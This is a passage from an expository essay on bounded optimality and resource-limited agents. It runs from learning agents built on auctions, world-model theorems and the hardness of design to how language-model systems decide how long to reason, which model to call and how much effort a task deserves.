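- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its advice, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards must grow without limit.

So the agent may ignore a hypothesis that predicts an attractive outcome only if that hypothesis has a bad enough record. It has to keep testing such hypotheses forever, but it can test them less and less often.

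Savage's problem of the remote digit of π illustrates this. In each round, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.2 and a bet that pays 1 if some very remote digit is a 7. If no hypothesis fast enough to be considered can predict the digits better than chance, the bet pays 0.1 on average, and any hypothesis that keeps predicting more will build up a shortfall. The agent learns to value the bet at 0.1 and take the sure reward. If the digit is easy to compute, some hypothesis will compute it and predict the reward correctly, and the agent will learn to rely on that hypothesis.

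The theory also covers environments in which the agent's choices are predicted. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a sealed box, which contains 1 if a reliable predictor expects the agent not to take it, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its own decision in advance would always want the other option. Under the theory, the hypothesis "take the sure reward and expect 0.5" is accurate every time it is followed, so the agent's estimate can fall below 0.5 only a finite number of times. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must earn at least 0.5 per round in the long run. The fraction of rounds in which it takes the box must therefore tend to zero.

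Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget and bids up to the reward it predicts. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends, and that bidder pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.8 and earns 0.5 loses 0.3 each time, so a budget of 3 lasts for ten rounds. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so one that has run out can bid again later. The agent therefore uses experience for the checks that AIXI*tl* does with proofs.

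The idea grew out of *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. The market's prices count as reasonable beliefs if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The later theory applies a similar test to choices.

The running time is good. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes on the order of g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes, as long as it grows without limit. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and adds more over time, so those late in the list are tested late. If it adds one each time the number of rounds doubles, the hundredth is first tested after more than 10<sup>29</sup> rounds. The agent avoids the exponential computation that AIXI*tl* does before every action, but it can take far longer to learn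 anything useful.

The agent also judges a hypothesis by the reward in the same round, so it gives no credit for a sacrifice that pays off later, such as the service station's investment in its reputation. And it has to test bad advice, which is reasonable for small bets but not for a decision that could destroy the agent. The record-keeping is probably the most useful part for a designer. A system can compare advice from several sources by the reward each one predicted and the reward its advice produced, without a model of why any of them succeeds.

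### Does a capable agent need a world model anyway?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could respond to what it perceives without storing a description of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designer put one there.

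A "bounded" agent here has a limit on its failure rate, but it may use any amount of time and memory. If the failure rate δ is 0.1, the agent must reach every goal of up to n steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We ask the agent to bring about one of two results in 100 pulls, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent goes for the likelier one. Repeating the question with other numbers shows where its choice switches, which gives an estimate of the probability. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

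√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with an even chance and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same 0.07 bound if it can handle goals of 901 steps. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the error at 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1 can be almost five times P, so the agent might know almost nothing about that event. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's conditions.

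Kim and Lee proved that an agent without an explicit world model can be close to optimal, and the service-station agent needed only four numbers. Both agents pursue a single kind of reward, so neither case conflicts with the theorem, which applies to agents that can take on many different goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful model from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action.

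The theorem does imply that an agent with too little memory must fail at some goals. In a world without chance, P is always 0 or 1, so the error is zero and the agent's policy encodes the result of every action exactly. A world with a million states and ten actions has ten million such results, and each takes about 20 bits to record. If the results follow no pattern, the full list takes 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. An agent with less room than that for its program and memory must fail completely at some achievable goal. A designer who can't provide enough memory has to decide which goals the agent can do without, or hope that the results follow enough of a pattern to be compressed.

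The theorem does not cover computing time, since a policy can contain a model that takes a lot of computation to use. It also assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent can fully observe, which rules out the web and most of the other environments that led researchers to study small agents. Finally, it applies only to agents that are competent from their first move, which excludes the price predictor while it is relearning its task each season.

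## Who finds the best program, and for which world?

A small agent's success depends on choices its designer makes in advance, such as what its memory records. Under bounded optimality, the designer has to choose the whole program. A best program always exists because only finitely many programs fit on the machine, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it.

The chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> candidate programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Exhaustive chess search was too slow by a factor of 10<sup>50</sup>, which has only 51 digits, so trying every program would take far longer than solving chess by brute force. Each candidate would also have to play many games, because its value is an average over opponents. Distinguishing two programs whose average scores differ by 0.01 can take about 20,000 games per program.

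Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, argued that bounded optimality is the right goal for agent design. The theory makes the designer responsible for being rational instead of the agent, Das wrote, "but the burden still exists," and two problems remain open. Designers usually can't find the best program or prove that a program is the best. A program is also best only for some expected set of tasks, and it isn't obvious how to choose that set.

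### Which tasks should the program suit?

Suppose the mail sorter's letters have deadlines of either 6 or 8 seconds, and the machine can't detect which. The 5-second procedure always finishes in time and is worth 0.5. The 7-second procedure is worth 0.7 if the deadline is 8 seconds and nothing if it is 6. If 80% of letters allow 8 seconds, the slower procedure is worth 0.56 on average and is the better program, but if only 60% do, its average falls to 0.42 and the faster one is better. The two are equally good when five letters in seven, or about 71%, allow 8 seconds.

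For a stable task like this one, the designer can collect data. With a sample of 100 letters, the designer would identify the better program about 98% of the time in either case. Russell and Subramanian's definition also allows for a designer who is still unsure. If 60% and 80% seem equally likely, the designer should expect 70% of letters to allow 8 seconds. The slower procedure is then worth 0.49, so the faster one is still slightly better.

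Sampling is much less useful for an agent that has to learn unfamiliar tasks. Das imagined an agent called Mary who sees 100 lists of numbers, one at a time. For each list, she predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, then finds out the answer and scores a point if she was right. She could store every example and retrain an elaborate classifier each time, or use a simple method that updates its predictions as each example comes in. Das concluded that no algorithm is clearly the best across domains, even if we specify exactly how much computing Mary can do.

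The best program also depends on the range of tasks. An agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets has to share its memory and time among all three. The best program for the whole set may therefore be worse at each task than a specialist program on the same machine. Das suggested that some human departures from decision theory might result from a similar compromise.

Das advised testing programs on the problems they would face once deployed, and using the best program found so far. This is good advice, but the problems an agent will face can depend on the agent. If a trading program does well, more people will use it and other traders will respond, so its designer can't sample the resulting market in advance. A designer could try to avoid choosing tasks by using Hutter's universal prior, but would then have to choose a universal machine.

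A cautious designer might prefer a program that does tolerably well whatever the tasks are. In the example, the 5-second procedure scores 0.5 for any mix of deadlines, while the slower one could score 0. But if every letter allows 8 seconds, choosing the 5-second procedure lowers the score by 0.2.

### How hard is the search?

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. Dynamic programming found the best of the mail sorter's 2<sup>40</sup> lists in about 1.3 million steps. To show that a search is hard, one has to show that every possible method is slow, not just trial and error.

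Russell and Subramanian had no such proof for their own problem with a general distribution of deadlines, but they reported a partial result by John Binder. Any algorithm that can learn about the deadline only by querying the probability that the deadline has come by a given time needs an exponential number of queries in the worst case.

Most other hardness results depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

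*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) examines the theory, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that people rely on a "toolbox" of simple heuristics that suit their surroundings. In the formal version, a heuristic is a short list of rules such as "if this cue is present, take that action", with a default action at the end. Another list of the same kind selects which heuristic to use. A toolbox's score is the proportion of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. With ten actions and 40 events that might serve as cues, there are about 10<sup>86</sup> possible toolboxes.

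Rich and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that achieves a required score is NP-hard, by translating a known NP-hard problem, Dominating Set, into a problem about toolboxes. An example of Dominating Set is placing fire stations in at most k towns so that every town has a station or borders a town that has one. In the translated problem, an agent faces one situation for each town, in which it should answer "yes", and one empty situation, in which it should answer "no". In a town's situation, the agent observes a signal for that town and for each of its neighbours.

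The agent can use k rules of the form "if this town's signal is present, answer yes", with "no" as the default. These rules always give the right answer if and only if stations in the k towns they mention would cover the county. A fast general method for designing toolboxes would therefore also be a fast general method for placing fire stations.

The problem stays NP-hard even if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. Updating a toolbox is also hard, even when the environment changes by only one event, action or situation at a time. Otherwise, a designer could solve the original problem quickly by starting with an almost empty environment and updating the toolbox as each piece is added. Small changes in the world can require a complete redesign, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

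Rich and colleagues also proved that the problem is hard for any required score above zero, but the results for low scores need environments in which no single action is satisfactory often enough to reach the required score. If there are two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, for example, an agent can score at least 50% by always taking the action that is satisfactory more often.

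In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) found a similar boundary for an agent that has to interpret evidence. The agent knows exactly how the world produces each signal, as an investor might know how a company's finances and accounting methods produce its annual report. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.6. An agent that ignores the signal still gets at least 60% of the best possible expected payoff. Liu proved that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time program can guarantee more than 60% for every signal and every way of producing signals. So a designer can't avoid the search by writing down the ideal rule and looking for a fast program that always comes close to it. But if there aren't too many possible signals and the agent may occasionally fail, it can get close to the best payoff by running simulations.

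Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extended the hardness result to "resource-rational" designs, which must reach a minimum quality of action with limited resources. They also proved that a perfectly rational design is easy to produce, because one short program that compares every action in every possible situation, as the exhaustive chess program does, works for all environments. The design problem becomes hard when the program has to be fast.

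### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis help?

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the assumption that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. It was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation.

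*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, lists results that had assumed ETH. One was that no algorithm for finding k people in a network who all know one another can do much better than trying every group of k. Such results have lost their support, as would any similar claim about exactly how long the search for a small toolbox must take.

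The theorems by Rich and colleagues and by Liu assume P ≠ NP or other unproved statements about which problems have efficient algorithms, but not ETH. OpenAI's algorithm takes much longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict those assumptions, and the design problem is still intractable if they are true.

The refutation has no practical effect on the search either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound begins to differ from exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses reaches 2<sup>131071</sup>, which has more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a problem of that size. The objection to asymptotic bounded optimality is that a constant can hide almost any amount of computing, and this is an extreme case.

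### Can the designer avoid or share the work?

Das argued that it makes more sense to require a large optimisation from the designer once than from the agent before every decision. If a search takes a day of computing and saves a millisecond per decision, it has saved as much time as it took after about 86 million decisions. But a search has to finish before it can save any time, and testing 2<sup>100</sup> programs at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. The tasks also have to stay the same long enough for the search to make up the time it took, since adapting to even a small change can be as hard as starting again. So optimising only once is a good reason to run an approximate search, including the training that Sunehag's acquisition depth measures, but no reason to expect to find the best program.

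Designers can also restrict the programs they consider, as Russell and Subramanian did, but only some restrictions make the design problem easier. Toolboxes are very simple programs, yet designing them is NP-hard even with two actions and a single heuristic. The mail sorter was easier to design because the benefit of adding a procedure depended only on when it finished and which procedure came before it. In a toolbox, the benefit of a rule depends on which situations all the earlier rules already handle.

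Another option is to restrict the tasks. *Theory Before the Test* discusses an animal deciding where to forage. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal never has to consider more than five sites. A designer who chooses such a restriction should check that real tasks satisfy it.

A third suggestion is to leave the search to evolution or learning. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed that evolution has already found good ways of making most of our decisions. Rich and colleagues replied in 2020 that evolution faces the same difficulty. It relies on random variation and selection, and under standard assumptions random processes can't reliably solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either. Evolution may have been lucky, but they had already argued that luck is a poor explanation, just as it would be for a coin that landed tails 100 times in a row.

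They suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way that makes its problems easier than the worst case, but they don't claim to know how. Engineers can accept this gap more easily than psychologists, because a trained program may be useful even if nobody can explain why the search for it succeeded. But the theorems still give engineers reason not to assume that the same training method will work in a very different environment.

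Researchers can also automate the search. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the best strategy relative to an environment and a particular brain's resources, and treats finding it as a metalevel decision process. This makes the problem precise enough for a computer to work on, but exact solutions are practical only for small problems, and a researcher still has to specify the environment.

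The best defence of bounded optimality is probably that a standard can be useful even if no one reaches it. Das pointed out that if one program outperforms another on the same tasks with the same resources, we should use it. We can make this comparison without knowing the optimum. Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used a more modest version of the standard, in which a system picks the best of its available strategies.

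Comparing programs doesn't tell a designer when to stop looking for a better one, but an upper limit on what any program could achieve can help. With the three procedures and the random deadline, a machine that knew each deadline in advance would score 0.37 on average, so no list can score higher. A designer with a list worth 0.24 would know that at most 0.13 remained to gain. The true gap between that list and the best one was only 0.01, but even a loose limit helps the designer decide whether more work is worthwhile. Chess programmers have no comparable limit that accounts for the machine and the clock.

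### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

If a theorist may choose the constraints freely, bounded optimality is an empty standard, because any program is the best one for a machine that can run nothing else. The economist John Conlisk, whom Das cites, summarised the worry that without optimising models, economics would turn into a "hodge podge of ad hoc hypotheses" that could fit every fact. But an optimising model raises the same worry if the theorist can choose any costs.

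*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) discusses models in which computation lowers an agent's utility. Such models can explain why it is rational to give more weight to evidence heard early, and why two people with different initial beliefs may reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. These explanations may be right, but if people had instead given more weight to recent evidence, a theorist could have explained that too, by assuming that remembering older evidence lowers utility.

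A theory with only one adjustable cost is less flexible. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a planning strategy by

expected reward − λN

where N is the number of planning operations and λ is the cost of each one. Suppose that two operations lead to a reward of 12, five lead to 14, and ten lead to 20. The two-operation strategy is best if λ is above 1, and the ten-operation strategy is best if λ is below 1. The five-operation strategy is never best, so someone who uses it contradicts the theory whatever λ is. A theorist could still rescue the theory by adding another constraint, for example that this person can't perform more than five operations and finds the first few unusually easy.

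Defenders of the approach answer that researchers should fix the costs and constraints independently before making predictions. Suppose a separate experiment shows that a person's λ is 2. The theory then predicts that this person will use two operations in the task above. If all the rewards are tripled, it predicts ten operations, because ten would give a net score of 40 and either alternative would give 32. If the person still uses two, that result refutes this version of the theory.

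The psychologist John Anderson proposed a similar procedure, which Rich and colleagues describe. The researcher specifies the goals, models the environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with the evidence. The researcher then refines the theory and repeats the process. But if refining the theory means adjusting the limits after every failure until it fits, the fit is not evidence for the theory. The revised limits have to predict something new, as Lieder's method did for risky choices. In the foraging example, a limit of five sites predicts that the animal's performance will break down when it has to consider more than five.

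Das proposed a different way to limit the theorist's freedom. An economist who models traders should give them the program that the economist would use to trade in that market. This stops the economist from choosing a program just because it fits the data. However, it works as a model of people only if they are about as good at the task as the best known program, and that assumption needs testing. Theories that give up on optimality also need a constraint. Rich and colleagues point out that unless the toolbox theory sets a minimum score, even an agent that never chooses a satisfactory action would count as rational.

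The charge is weaker against engineers, because they can measure a chip's speed and memory before they write the program. But they have more freedom to choose the tasks and the utility function. A developer who tests a program on ten sets of tasks and reports only the one where it beat its rivals can make almost any program look best.

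## Do today's AI agents use any of these principles?

Most AI agents today are language models running in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, reads the result and continues until it signals that the task is done. Designers have to decide how long the model should reason, which model should handle a request, and how much computing to spend on a whole task. Each decision trades the quality of the result against the computing it takes. The theories are about this tradeoff, but designers may arrive at a design that fits a theory without having used it.

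### How long should a model reason?

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers, and this usually improves the answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of one small model with its reasoning switched on and off. The model's accuracy was 53.0% with reasoning off, using an average of 1,943 tokens, and 77.1% with it on, using an average of 8,728.

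Too much reasoning can lower accuracy, though. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The experiments cut the model off at the limit and added "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it tried to finish early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, further reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this threshold was lower for easy problems. Some of the loss may come from forcing the model to continue when it was ready to answer.

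De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used Russell and Wefald's value of computation to teach models when reasoning pays. They scored each piece of reasoning by

log P(right answer, given the reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ × (number of tokens)

where P is the model's own probability and γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.01 and 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%. The score is log 4 − 1, or about 0.39. Another 50 tokens that raised the probability to 90% would lower the score to almost zero, so the shorter version is better.

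De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four pieces of reasoning for each practice question, discarded those that scored below the question's average and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this for five rounds. They compared the result with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any reasoning that leads to a correct answer, however long. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method reached 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens, against STaR's 61.9% with 215. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached 50.1% with 171 tokens, against 47.4% with 223. Of these differences, only those in token count exceed the margin of error.

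The models may have learned to write less on every question rather than when reasoning helps. De Sabbata and colleagues checked this by separating the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The smaller model used 72 tokens on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones, a much sharper distinction than with STaR. The larger model's reasoning was 36% shorter on easy questions, but STaR achieved the same reduction.

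This method clearly came from the theory, but its score isn't quite the value of computation. The value of computation is a forecast, whereas De Sabbata and colleagues score finished reasoning, with the right answer already known. The logarithm also distorts the benefit. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the score, while raising it from 40% to 60% adds only 0.4, although the second change is much more likely to affect which answer the model gives. De Sabbata and colleagues didn't prove that the trained models reason for the best possible length.

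Later methods have made larger savings on longer reasoning. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) interrupt recordings of a model's reasoning at up to 40 points each and ask the model for its answer so far. (This is Chris Russell of Oxford, not Subramanian's co-author.) On one problem about a pie chart, the model had the right answer, 107°, after 1,235 tokens. It then changed to 106°, later changed back, and kept the same answer from 1,573 tokens onwards. Brown and colleagues train the model to stop at any point after which its answer no longer changes, and to continue at earlier points.

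A stable wrong answer also counts as a reason to stop, because the remaining reasoning didn't correct it. This is close to the principle that a computation is worthless if it can't change the choice. However, Brown and colleagues' training objective contains no estimate of the value of computation, and they took the stability test from a 2025 paper on language models by Liu and Wang.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut the average output of a 4-billion-parameter model from 4,829 tokens to 2,904. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%, a difference that could be chance. For an 8-billion-parameter model, output fell from 5,112 tokens to 3,135 and accuracy from 95.7% to 95.5%. Each training run for the smaller model took about 56 minutes on a single graphics chip, not counting the recordings. Training includes a KL-divergence penalty for changing the model's other predictions.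 Without this penalty, the model often failed to produce an answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03%.

It may be possible to cut a good deal more reasoning. In a separate sample, 88% of the smaller model's recordings contained an early correct answer, typically about a fifth of the way through, that never changed afterwards. But there is no way to tell at that point that the answer won't change, so some of the remaining reasoning is probably a reasonable precaution.

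Papers on other methods report similar or larger savings. *ESTAR* (2026) describes a learned stopping method that cut reasoning from 4,799 tokens to 1,290 while accuracy held at about 75%. The method in *SyncThink* (2026) needs no training and uses the model's probabilities to detect when it is ready to answer. It scored 62.0% with about 656 tokens, compared with 61.2% with 2,141 tokens for full reasoning. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a separate model that reads an agent's reasoning as it appears and determines when there is enough to choose an action. This separate model needs only the text, so it can work with models whose internal signals are hidden.

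None of these results proves that a trained model stops at the best time. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) does prove that, among all stopping rules based on the model's current state, the best one stops exactly when answering now is worth at least as much as continuing, given that state. But this follows almost directly from the definitions, as in Hay and colleagues' metalevel decision process, and a designer still has to estimate what continuing is worth.

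The designers could have come close to this performance by trial and error, but not by testing token limits alone. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 87.7% on MATH-500, using an average of 3,115 tokens. DEER, a 2025 method that writes trial answers and stops when the model is confident in one, did much better. When unfinished answers count as wrong, DEER scored 94.8% with 3,153 tokens in one setting, and Brown and colleagues' method scored 94.4% with about 2,900. A designer can find a good confidence level for DEER by testing several. Brown and colleagues also used testing to choose how strongly to encourage stopping, trying two values on 144 practice problems.

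These comparisons also depend on the unit used to measure computation. Sunehag describes tokens as a practical proxy for the actual work, but says the relation between the two varies between implementations. The token counts for DEER include its trial answers but not the computation needed to process its input.

### Which model should answer?

Many developers have access to several language models, and the best one is rarely the cheapest. *Routing* means choosing one model for each request before any model answers. In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers first, and the system calls a more expensive one only if the first answer doesn't look good enough.

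Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, worked out the best way to do both within an average budget. Their router picks the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

where λ depends on the budget. In their example, one model costs 0.9 per request and another costs 1. The cheaper model has an estimated quality of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on code, while the other has 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on code. With λ = 1, the router sends mathematics to the first model and code to the second. On general questions, the qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the two models tie. The router then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that use up the budget exactly.

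This is almost the same as Russell and Subramanian's formula for delay penalised at a fixed rate, q<sub>i</sub> − ct<sub>i</sub>. Theirs uses one average quality for each procedure, whereas the router estimates each model's quality on the request at hand. Dekoninck and colleagues derived the router's formula through linear optimisation, building on earlier routers, so they seem to have discovered it independently.

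A cascade is closer to the sequences of classifiers that can answer "I don't know". Language models are less reliable at indicating when they don't know, so the designer needs another way to estimate whether an answer is good. After each answer, Dekoninck and colleagues' cascade updates its estimates and compares stopping with running one more model, two more, and so on. Looking only at the next model can fail because that model may be poor at this request and the one after it good. The one-step rule failed similarly for the chess player with two replies to check. Dekoninck and colleagues also proposed *cascade routing*, which can call the models in any order and skip some.

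They proved that all three strategies are optimal, but only relative to the estimates of quality and cost. For the two that can call several models, the proof also treats the estimates at each step as fixed. It counts the full cost of a plan to run three models, even though the system could stop after the first good answer. In the chess example, if the player had to make both checks, they would be worthwhile only at a cost below 0.0625 each, but being able to stop after the first raises the limit to about 0.083. So the theorem leaves open whether another program could do better with the same models and budget.

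The table gives scores from their experiments, averaged over a range of budgets. For RouterBench, a collection of questions with recorded answers from 11 models, they simulated estimates with different amounts of error. For SWE-bench's software problems, they assumed the system could check each answer with the benchmark's own tests. For the multiple-choice questions, they had only rough estimates based on the models' probabilities.

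| Method | RouterBench, small errors | RouterBench, large errors | SWE-bench | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture of models | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 74.3 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 | 74.9 |
| Cascade with a simple threshold | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 74.8 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues' cascade | 84.5 | 70.3 | 53.2 | 75.5 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

The threshold cascade moves on to the next model whenever the estimated quality of the last answer is below a fixed number, which a designer can choose by trial and error. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that it matches their own cascade only under restrictive conditions, such as every request costing the same. The threshold cascade did badly on SWE-bench because the tests only pass or fail an answer. With any threshold, it therefore either stops at the first answer or continues until it gets a correct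 one, even on problems that none of the models can solve. The mathematics therefore helped on SWE-bench, but a real programmer wouldn't have the benchmark's tests. On the multiple-choice questions, where the estimates were realistic, the best method gained little more than one point over a fixed mixture.

Better estimates are hard to get. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the five most accurate methods differed by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. One very simple method, which picks the model that did best on the most similar past requests, averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best method.

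The best routers still scored 11 to 29 points below an "oracle" that picks a correct model whenever there is one. No real router could match the oracle, because it sees the answers before choosing. But little of the gap comes from models answering correctly by luck. When Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on one benchmark and took the majority result, the oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. They think routers mostly learn which models are good overall, not which will succeed on a particular request. Training eight routers with more than ten times as much data, larger networks and further tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.2 points. They suggest letting the router see part of a model's output before it decides, which would use extra computation that might improve the choice.

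*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from routing with 13 leading models. At the best settings tested, the best routers either improved on the average accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, by up to 4%, or matched it for up to 31.7% less money. Several routers failed to beat GPT-5, and the accuracy of a commercial one, OpenRouter, was 24.7% lower, though it chose from a different set of models. Avengers-Pro, the method with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost, relies on grouping similar requests. So for routing, designers can do about as well by recording which model works best on which kind of request. The theory seems more useful for cascades, provided there is a good way to check the answers.

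### How much effort does a whole task deserve?

An agent can also waste effort by doing far more than a task requires. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), Yin and Feng give the example of replacing one icon on a web page with another that is already there. An agent may spend minutes rereading the whole project before changing two lines. They measure this waste by

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

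where the minimum is the cost of the cheapest sequence of steps that reliably completes the task. A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means the agent used five times as much as it needed. The cost is a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read.

In their proposed method, E3, the agent estimates how much of the project the task involves, tries the smallest edit that might work, and widens its search only if a check fails. They tested it on 121 simulated editing tasks, for each of which the solution requiring the least work was known. Some tasks involved one place in one file, some involved two files, and the hardest also required a change in a place that a simple text search wouldn't find.

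| Strategy | Tasks completed | Average cost | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Fixed search-and-edit loop | 67% | 17.2 | 1.29 |
| Adaptive retrieval | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| E3 | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheapest solution | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

The headline saving of 85% is relative to a strategy that reads every file, which Yin and Feng describe as an extreme case. A fairer comparison is with adaptive retrieval, which reads the files it finds by searching and follows their connections to others. E3's cost was 16% lower than adaptive retrieval's. E3 did better on the easy tasks but worse on the hardest ones, where its waste was 0.73, compared with 0.42 for adaptive retrieval. The instructions for some of those tasks made them sound simple, so E3 started too small and had to try again.

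Without the estimate, E3 cost about as much as adaptive retrieval, and without the chance to widen its search and try again, it completed only 85% of tasks. The estimate came from simple rules that matched phrases such as "across the codebase". When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to avoid those phrases, the estimates became much less accurate, but E3 still completed every task and its cost rose by only 9%.

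The simulation compared strategies without using a language model, so Yin and Feng tested the question in the paper's title separately. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, five tasks in a real software library of ten files, and ran each task three times with each of three sets of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, the model opened only one to four files on average, so the extreme waste didn't appear. It used an average of 80,503 tokens with E3's instructions, 83,878 with an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting, and 98,611 when told to read everything. The ordinary loop succeeded in all 15 runs and E3 in 14, failing once because of the provider's usage limit. E3's 4% saving relative to the ordinary loop is too small to distinguish from chance with 15 runs each.

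E3 resembles the theory more than it follows from it. Like iterative deepening and the doubling schedule, it starts small and expands after a failure, and its measure of waste is a kind of regret. Yin and Feng discuss bounded rationality and metareasoning as related work, but they trace the design to the analysis of power grids, where a solver begins with a rough estimate and refines it. They proved no optimality result for E3. It has only three levels of search to start from, so a designer could easily compare them by testing.

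Other agents decide explicitly how to use resources. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes an agent that weighs the expected value of each tool query's result against a penalty for making the query, and it cites Russell and Wefald as a source of the idea. The penalty rises as the network becomes congested and delays build up. The paper presents this changing penalty as its main departure from earlier metareasoning, although research on robots had already let the penalty for thinking depend on the robot's situation, as in the radioactive area.

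*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which cites De Sabbata and colleagues' work, describes an agent that reasons about how to use a computing budget. In tests on four benchmarks with three leading models, it beat directly controlled agents in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also kept improving with larger budgets, where the other agents often levelled off. It did better partly because it used more of its budget, so the results don't show that it got more from each unit of computing. They do suggest that an agent can fail by stopping too early as well as by doing too much.

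### Goals and budgets in computer science

An operating system normally limits a program's memory or running time without any information about the program's purpose. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that agents need something different. Computer scientists have long organised their work around basic units such as the file and the process (a running program). Foster proposes adding the agent to these units, and writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

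Foster proposes that an agent's budget should depend on the value of its goal. Suppose an agent has spent $4 on a task, and another dollar would give it a 30% chance of success. If success is worth $10, the expected gain is $3 and the agent should continue. If success is worth $2, the expected gain is $0.60, less than the extra dollar, and the agent should stop. A fixed limit of $4 would stop it in both cases. This is the same reasoning as the value of computation, but Foster draws mainly on Simon's bounded rationality.

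Foster also wants a system to predict overspending, because an agent that rents computers or calls paid services may run up a large bill before anyone notices. As its budget runs low, the agent should simplify its approach or ask for a larger budget instead of failing. Foster recommends enforcing important limits with a small, separate program that the agent can't override. Such a program is much easier to verify than a language model that makes new plans as it runs.

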